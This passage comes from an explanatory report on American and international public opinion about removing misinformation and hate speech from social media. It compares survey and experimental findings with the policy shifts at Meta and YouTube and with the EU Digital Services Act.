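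The Max Planck study could not rule out party promotion, meaning that Republicans might have left election denial up because it helped Trump. The experiment with headlines makes this less likely, since Republicans there were just as reluctant to remove false claims that hurt their own party as ones that helped it.

### Hate speech

Hate speech offers another test of the belief explanation, because people can disagree about whether to remove a hateful post without disagreeing about any fact. *Illusory interparty disagreement* reports a conjoint experiment from December 2023 in which 3,357 Americans each judged four series of posts attacking Black, Jewish, Palestinian or White people. In most versions of the case, Democrats were roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to remove the posts or suspend the account. The gap was smallest, at 4 points, for suspending accounts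 that had only criticised a group, and largest, at 25 points, for removing posts that dehumanised one.

The parties largely agreed on which posts were worse. Supporters of both were more likely to act on attacks against Black and Jewish people than on attacks against White people, and on more severe language than on milder language. Republicans did not give priority to protecting White people, although the researchers had expected them to. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to remove posts that attacked White people. The main exception was posts about Palestinians, which only Democrats acted on more often than attacks against White people. As in the Max Planck study, neither party was harsher on posts from the other side.

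Good Authority, a political science publication, describes much the same pattern in another experiment on offensive posts. Republicans always leaned the same way as Democrats but were in every case less likely to support moderation.

The partisan gap on hate speech, 10 to 20 points, is smaller than the 30 to 41 points for false headlines. The comparison is rough because the studies used different samples, questions and years. Some of the difference may come from disputes over facts, or from Americans associating the word "misinformation" with party politics. But since the parties also differ on hate speech, disagreement about what is true cannot be the whole explanation.

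Respondents also predicted what a typical supporter of each party would do, and they were often wrong. Democrats overestimated how many attacks on White people Republicans would remove, and underestimated how many attacks on Black, Jewish and Palestinian people they would remove. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would act on attacks against White people and, by a wide margin, on antisemitic posts, but were fairly accurate about attacks on Black people and Palestinians. The parties disagreed about how much to remove, but many people in each party thought the other protected only its own favoured groups.

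### Values or cues from party leaders

Kozyreva and colleagues suggest that the preference gap comes from political philosophy. Republicans may draw on a libertarian tradition that puts individual rights first, and Democrats on a modern liberalism that accepts limits on those rights for the good of society. The study measured neither outlook, but the forced choice between free expression and stopping disinformation fits this account.

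*Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* provides the broadest evidence for this, from a survey of 13,475 people in ten countries. Participants placed themselves on a scale from free speech to protection from harm and later read a post calling for the punishment of "filthy animals". In the United States and Sweden, people near the protection end were 30 percentage points more likely than those near the free speech end to want the platform to remove the post or suspend the account. The difference was smallest in Slovakia, at 11 points.

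Left-right ideology predicted people's answers less reliably than values did. People on the right were less supportive of removal and suspension in most of the countries, but ideology made no clear difference in Slovakia or South Africa. Values predicted answers even there, which suggests they are more than a by-product of American party politics. However, the question about values is very close to the decision it predicts, since someone who says that preventing harm matters more than free speech has almost said that a hateful post should come down. The correlation also doesn't show where people got their values.

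Voters may have adopted their views on removing online content from politicians and now hold them sincerely. Appel and colleagues point out that Republican leaders have in recent years presented such removal as censorship, while Democratic leaders have generally supported moderation. Kozyreva and colleagues acknowledge that party cues were available on the topics they chose, and that the party gap might be different on other topics.

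The main evidence for this explanation is that the parties have switched positions. Appel and colleagues cite 2009 research by Lindner and Nosek in which Democrats were more protective of free speech than Republicans. In 2003 Lynn Woolsey, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, warned that concentrated media ownership could lead to censorship. Twenty years later Nicholas Langworthy, a Republican member, complained that technology companies were censoring conservatives. Deep differences in values should not reverse so quickly, unless different people joined each party or the debate is now about a different kind of speech. The second is a real possibility, because Democrats still object to censorship when the issue is banning textbooks.

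Republicans may also expect moderation to work against them. False content on social media favours Republicans more often than Democrats, and Appel and colleagues suggest that this could have made Republicans warier of removal in general. A Republican who distrusts the whole system might refuse to remove any headline, whichever side it helped. Appel and colleagues' experiment could not distinguish this distrust from a principled commitment to free speech.

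*Valuing Free Speech*, an Oxford master's thesis by Berry, tested party cues directly by showing Americans invented tweets attributed to the Senate leadership of one party or the other. The tweets were modelled on politicians' calls for unity after the attempted assassination of Trump in July 2024. Some called for more moderation of online content, some for less, and some for limits on public speech offline. A control group saw no tweet. Among the 3,181 participants, the tweets did not consistently change support for content moderation within either party or among independents. They did affect answers to a few secondary questions. For example, Republicans and independents became less supportive of action by private companies after reading a Republican message against moderation.

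Berry concludes that the party divide probably reflects lasting differences in values. The experiment was a weak test of the alternative, that party leaders shape people's views. He told participants that the tweets were hypothetical, and about 40% of those who saw one could later identify who had sent it but not what it said. The tweets showed more signs of an effect among participants who remembered both. He compares the results to those of a pilot study and accepts that a sustained campaign by politicians might change people's minds. Most participants had also been hearing from their party's leaders about online censorship for years. If those messages had already shaped their views, one more tweet would probably make little difference.

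## What the authors concluded for platform rules, and how it has held up

Kozyreva and colleagues hope that platforms will use findings like theirs to write moderation rules that the public accepts as legitimate. They start from network communitarianism, a theory of internet regulation which holds that no approach to moderation is legitimate unless it involves the online community. Platforms therefore can't assume that users will endorse their policies, and should find out what users would do facing the same decisions. The authors add that good survey evidence makes it harder for politicians and chief executives to make self-serving claims about what the public wants.

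Respondents paid little attention to who had posted misinformation and much more to the harm it caused and whether the account had shared misinformation before. The authors see this as consistent with impartial rules, since a rule based on the offence treats every account holder alike.

Because respondents were more reluctant to suspend accounts than to remove posts, the authors conclude that suspension needs more care and a higher standard of proof. They also invoke proportionality, the principle that harsh measures are justified only when strictly necessary, so they say a platform should first try warning labels, fact-checking labels and prompts that slow the spread of a false claim.

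The advice to try milder measures first rests on that principle, not on the experiment, which gave respondents no option to label a post or limit its reach. The higher standard of proof also goes beyond the data, because every case stated what the account had posted and what happened next, so respondents never had to decide how much evidence was enough. Their answers do show that people want stronger reasons for suspending someone, such as deaths or a repeated offence.

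The authors concede that because people's willingness to act varied widely by topic, policymakers have to work out how harmful misinformation is in each area by assessing its potential consequences. That assessment may not agree with public opinion. Respondents were most lenient on climate change denial, but delay in dealing with climate change could hurt far more people than any of the violent incidents in the scenarios. A platform that based its rules on potential harm might therefore have to be strict about climate change denial.

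### Public opinion and the right to speak

According to the paper, people's preferences are "not the only benchmark" for platform rules, but ignoring them altogether risks undermining trust in the rules. In the Max Planck Society's press release, Jason Reifler repeated this point, and Mark Leiser said that regulation needs general acceptance as well as clear rules. Stephan Lewandowsky said the results showed that "so-called free-speech absolutists such as Elon Musk" were out of touch with public opinion. Musk had recently taken over Twitter, dropped its policy on COVID-19 misinformation and reinstated suspended accounts.

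If an absolutist is someone who would remove nothing that is legal, the evidence supports Lewandowsky. Even respondents who put free expression first removed Holocaust denial more often than not. *Public Attitudes on Content Moderation and Freedom of Expression*, a summary from the German digital research institute bidt, reports that the ten-country survey of free speech values found absolutists to be a small minority almost everywhere. But 47% of the Max Planck respondents chose free expression over stopping disinformation, and many of them may share some of Musk's views without being absolutists. In the experiments on offensive posts that Good Authority describes, most Americans wanted the post to stay online in every case but one.

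Even a large majority wouldn't settle whether platforms should remove lawful speech. Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar, makes this objection to a different survey, by the Pew Research Center. In *Pew Survey Shows Growing Skepticism Toward Federal Censorship of Online Speech* (2025), he calls it "highly problematic" that most people trust others, especially government officials, to decide what is false. He draws on what the law professor Helen Norton describes as a negative theory of free speech, which holds that the Constitution protects speech more because governments are likely to abuse the power to regulate it than because speech is valuable.

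Calvert also cites *United States v. Alvarez*, a Supreme Court case about a man who lied about having won the Congressional Medal of Honor. The court concluded that a false statement loses its protection only if it also causes a legally recognised harm, such as fraud or damage to someone's reputation. Otherwise, the preferred remedy is for other people to answer it.

If free speech rights exist partly to protect unpopular speakers, a survey can't show when to override those rights. A rule based on public acceptance would give very little protection to someone who denies the Holocaust, for example, because that person has almost no public support.

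Kozyreva and colleagues accept much of this, including the danger that those in power will silence opponents. Their proposals are mainly for platforms, which have to decide what to allow whether or not they know what the public thinks. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case on Florida and Texas laws limiting moderation, the majority treated a platform's choices about what to include in its feed as protected expression.

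That answers the constitutional objection better than the moral one, because a few large companies can shut someone out of much of public debate without breaking any law. The authors' principle of proportionality limits how harshly a platform should treat that person, but it gives no guidance for cases where the public would accept a restriction that is unfair to an unpopular minority.

The two sides do agree that platforms should apply their rules consistently. FIRE, an American free speech organisation, considers the government the main threat to online speech, but it also criticises platforms for applying their rules haphazardly. Kozyreva and colleagues want platforms to develop a common policy and apply it openly and consistently.

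### American opinion since the study

Most Americans still favour restrictions on false information, though fewer than in 2023. Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online* (2025) reports a survey of 5,123 adults from February and March 2025 on whether technology companies and the government should restrict false information online, even if this limits freedom of information.

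| Want restrictions on false information | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By technology companies: all adults | 65% | 60% |
| Democrats | 81% | 73% |
| Republicans | about 47% | 47% |
| By the US government: all adults | 55% | 51% |
| Democrats | 70% | 58% |
| Republicans | 39% | 43% |

Pew's figures are shares of people, from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, so they are better evidence of majority support than the Max Planck study's shares of evaluations. However, Pew's question is more general and involves no particular post. Question wording also matters. MIT Sloan cites a 2023 survey in which 80% said platforms should try to reduce the spread of misinformation, a milder aim than restricting it at some cost to freedom.

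The party gap in support for restrictions by technology companies shrank from about 34 points to 26, because Democrats became less supportive. Calvert suggests that people are readier to let the government police falsehoods when their own party holds the White House. This fits the Pew figures, in which Democratic support for government restrictions was highest under Biden and lowest under Trump, while Republican support rose from 28% in 2021 to 43% in 2025. Lasting differences in political philosophy alone can't easily explain such changes. But Republican opinion on restrictions by technology companies hardly moved, so which party is in power can't explain everything either.

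Support for technology companies restricting extremely violent content fell even more, from 71% in 2023 to 58% in 2025. Americans seem to have become less supportive of moderation in general, not only of letting companies decide what is true.

### Other countries

Kozyreva and colleagues surveyed only Americans, and noted that Americans support free expression more than people elsewhere do. The ten-country survey, conducted in October and November 2024, confirms that the United States is unusual. It covered six European countries, the United States, Brazil, South Africa and Australia. According to the University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows*, 79% of all respondents wanted platforms to remove incitements to violence, compared with 63% of Americans. Only 17% of all respondents thought users should be allowed to post offensive content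 criticising particular groups, compared with 29% of Americans.

Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2025), in *What People Want from Platforms Isn’t What Musk and Zuckerberg Are Selling*, describe one survey question that dealt directly with misinformation. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 0, a platform "completely free of misinformation", to 10, one where people can post anything. Most leaned towards 0, though Americans were more likely than others to favour unrestricted posting. The wording makes moderation sound more attractive than it is in practice, because no platform can remove all misinformation without also deleting some true posts.

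Respondents were more cautious about moderation when the question was abstract. On the 100-point scale from free speech to protection from harm, the American average was 42.4, on the free speech side of the midpoint. Swedes leaned furthest towards free speech, at 37.4, and South Africans furthest towards protection, at 56.3. Theocharis and colleagues conclude that most people want some moderation and that "free speech vs. censorship" is a misleading choice. The averages are compatible with that, but they also show that Americans value free speech highly, even though most would restrict particular kinds of content.

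*Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* reports that 72.4% of the same respondents wanted the platform to remove the post about "filthy animals" or suspend the account. The figure was lowest in the United States, at 56.1%, and highest in France, at 82.1%. About 14% of Americans wanted the platform to do nothing, a larger share than in any other country surveyed.

Support for removing harmful misinformation is therefore likely to be at least as high in many other democracies as in the United States. The evidence is indirect, since the post was hate speech and made no factual claim. The paper also points out that if American companies with users worldwide base their rules on American ideas of free speech, people elsewhere may feel that the platforms fail to protect them.

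### Who should decide

People can want false posts removed without trusting the company that removes them. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans in the summer of 2023 who should decide whether online content is "harmfully misleading". Each participant judged 20 possible decision-makers, most of them panels that the researchers called juries. The juries varied in membership, size and qualifications, and in whether members discussed the content.

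The researchers asked participants to suppose that they disagreed with the decision, reasoning that an institution is legitimate if people accept its authority even when they dislike the result. They averaged answers to five questions, about topics such as fairness and trustworthiness, into a score from 1 to 7. The scores below are for three-person juries whose members did not discuss the content. Laypeople did not have to pass a qualifying test.

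| Decision-maker | Legitimacy score |
|---|---|
| Experts in the subject | 4.2 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Journalists | 3.7 |
| Politically balanced laypeople | 3.6 |
| Nationally representative laypeople | 3.4 |
| Users of the platform | 3.2 |
| Computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| Head of the company | 2.8 |
| Coin flip | 2.8 |

Participants considered the head of a social media company no more legitimate than a coin flip. But they rated a jury of 30 laypeople as legitimate as subject experts who did not confer, provided that the jury was representative or politically balanced, its members had passed a test of news knowledge, and they could discuss the content. A jury of 3,000 scored no higher than one of 30.

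Republicans gave experts lower scores than Democrats did, but still preferred them to a basic lay jury. Republicans preferred the best lay juries to the best expert panels, while Democrats preferred the experts. Republicans, like Democrats, gave lay juries higher scores when members had to pass a knowledge test. Martel and colleagues infer from this that Republicans object less to expertise than to the people who serve as experts.

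The low score for company heads can be consistent with two surveys on whether platforms or governments should be in charge, because people may prefer a company to a government and still not want its chief executive to make the decisions. In the Reuters Institute's *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content*, between 51% and 70% of people in each of eight countries wanted platforms rather than governments to have greater responsibility for content rules on social media and similar services. In the ten-country survey, which also offered individual citizens as an option, only 35% said platforms should be mainly responsible for keeping social media safe, while 31% chose citizens and 30% chose governments.

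The low score for algorithms is a bigger practical problem, because no panel could read every post on a large platform. Kozyreva and colleagues note that machine-learning software already removed most of the hate speech that Facebook took down, and that such software needs rules on matters such as whether to remove false claims about the climate or only those about COVID-19. Martel and colleagues suggest that expert or lay panels could set the standards for training and testing the software. People would then make the contested judgments, and the software would apply them at scale.

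Moderation software has changed since the 2023 survey. Jewish Insider (2026) reports that Meta now uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to find Holocaust denial, which people often express in coded language. But better detection does not help much if the platform leaves up what people report. Jewish Insider also cites an Anti-Defamation League report that Instagram, which Meta owns, had failed to remove 93% of the extremist and hateful content reported to it.

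### How platforms changed course

In June 2023, four months after the study appeared, YouTube stopped removing false claims about past US elections. According to TechYes' *YouTube election misinformation policy reversal*, the company said that removing them could limit political debate while doing little to prevent violence or other harm. The Max Planck authors also treated harm as the test, but they told respondents that the posts had led to violence, whereas YouTube doubted that removing such posts would do much to prevent it.

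In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said there had been "too much censorship". The fact-checkers had identified false posts for Meta to label and show to fewer people. Meta therefore gave up one of the milder measures that Kozyreva and colleagues recommend trying before removal. Martel and colleagues doubt that even Meta's right-leaning users wanted this change.

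The replacement, Community Notes, is also a mild measure. Users write notes that add context to a post, and Meta publishes a note only if people with different political views agree that it is useful. Involving laypeople and requiring some political balance could both make the system more acceptable to Republicans. But unlike the most trusted juries in the experiment by Martel and colleagues, its contributors do not deliberate.

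So far the notes have covered little. Mündges reports in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (2026) that more than 1.4 million American contributors had produced just over 50,000 published notes in a year and a half, about one for every 28 contributors. Mantzarlis found in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026) that notes appeared on just 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. By Meta's count, more than 200 million people in the United States saw notes in July 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many false posts had no note.

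In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, aiming to replace fact-checkers there too. Its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that the notes often rely on fact-checking, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The board wants Meta to keep both fact-checking and the notes.

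American politics had moved in the same direction. On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order in which he accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to censor speech and barred federal employees from unconstitutionally restricting it. The Federal Trade Commission later opened an inquiry into how platforms restrict users for what they say.

### The four topics in late 2026

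Meta still bases removal on harm in its *Misinformation* policy. It removes false claims that are likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes, and it consults outside experts on both the facts and the risk. This is close to what Kozyreva and colleagues propose, except that Meta has to estimate how likely harm is, while their respondents could treat the harm as certain. The results for the study's four topics differ widely.

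| Topic | Removed in the study | Meta's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Holocaust denial | 71% | Covered by its rules on hateful stereotypes |
| Election denial | 69% | Removes falsehoods about how to vote, who can vote and whether votes will count; does not list claims that a past election was stolen |
| Antivaccination | 66% | Removes specific claims, such as that vaccines cause autism |
| Climate change denial | 58% | Not on the list of misinformation it removes |

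Meta's rules match the respondents' ranking at the top and bottom, but not on election denial. Respondents removed election denial posts almost as often as Holocaust denial, while Meta's list focuses on falsehoods that could stop someone from voting. YouTube's *Elections misinformation policies* also prohibit misleading people about when, where or how to vote, and making false claims about whether a candidate is eligible.

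Meta treats Holocaust denial more strictly partly because the company handles it as a harmful stereotype rather than as misinformation. Under this classification, which appears in *Holocaust Denial Post*, Meta's response to its Oversight Board, the company need not decide whether a particular post is likely to cause imminent harm. The classification may also be closer to how respondents thought about such posts, which they were more willing to remove than any others.

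Meta removes vaccine claims that health authorities consider false and likely to make people refuse vaccination. It allows the claim that COVID-19 vaccines do not prevent infection, but not the same claim about polio vaccines. YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* bars claims that contradict health authorities on the safety, efficacy or ingredients of approved vaccines, and the policy can change when the authorities' guidance does. Relying on health authorities means the companies don't have to judge the science themselves. But a government with different views on vaccines could then change what users may say, and Calvert worries about this kind of power over speech.

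### Repeat offenders

Platform rules come closest to the authors' conclusions in how they treat repeated offences. If an account repeatedly shares the kinds of misinformation listed in the policy, Meta may show its posts to fewer people, restrict its advertising or remove it, so milder steps are possible before a ban. These penalties do not apply to every false claim, so under this policy someone could deny climate change every day without incurring them.

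Article 23 of the European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring platforms to suspend, after a warning and for a reasonable period, users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Platforms must consider the number of such posts, their share of the user's total posts, the seriousness of the posts and their consequences and, where possible, the user's intent. Harm and repetition also had the most influence on whether the Max Planck respondents chose to suspend an account.

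The article does not apply to legal misinformation, which is most of what the study covered. Holocaust denial is an exception in countries that prohibit it, such as Germany. For legal but harmful falsehoods, the Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that disinformation poses to society. A code of conduct on disinformation began as a voluntary agreement and was becoming part of this system in 2025, but Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 1* (2025) notes that some of the largest platforms had partly withdrawn from their commitments.
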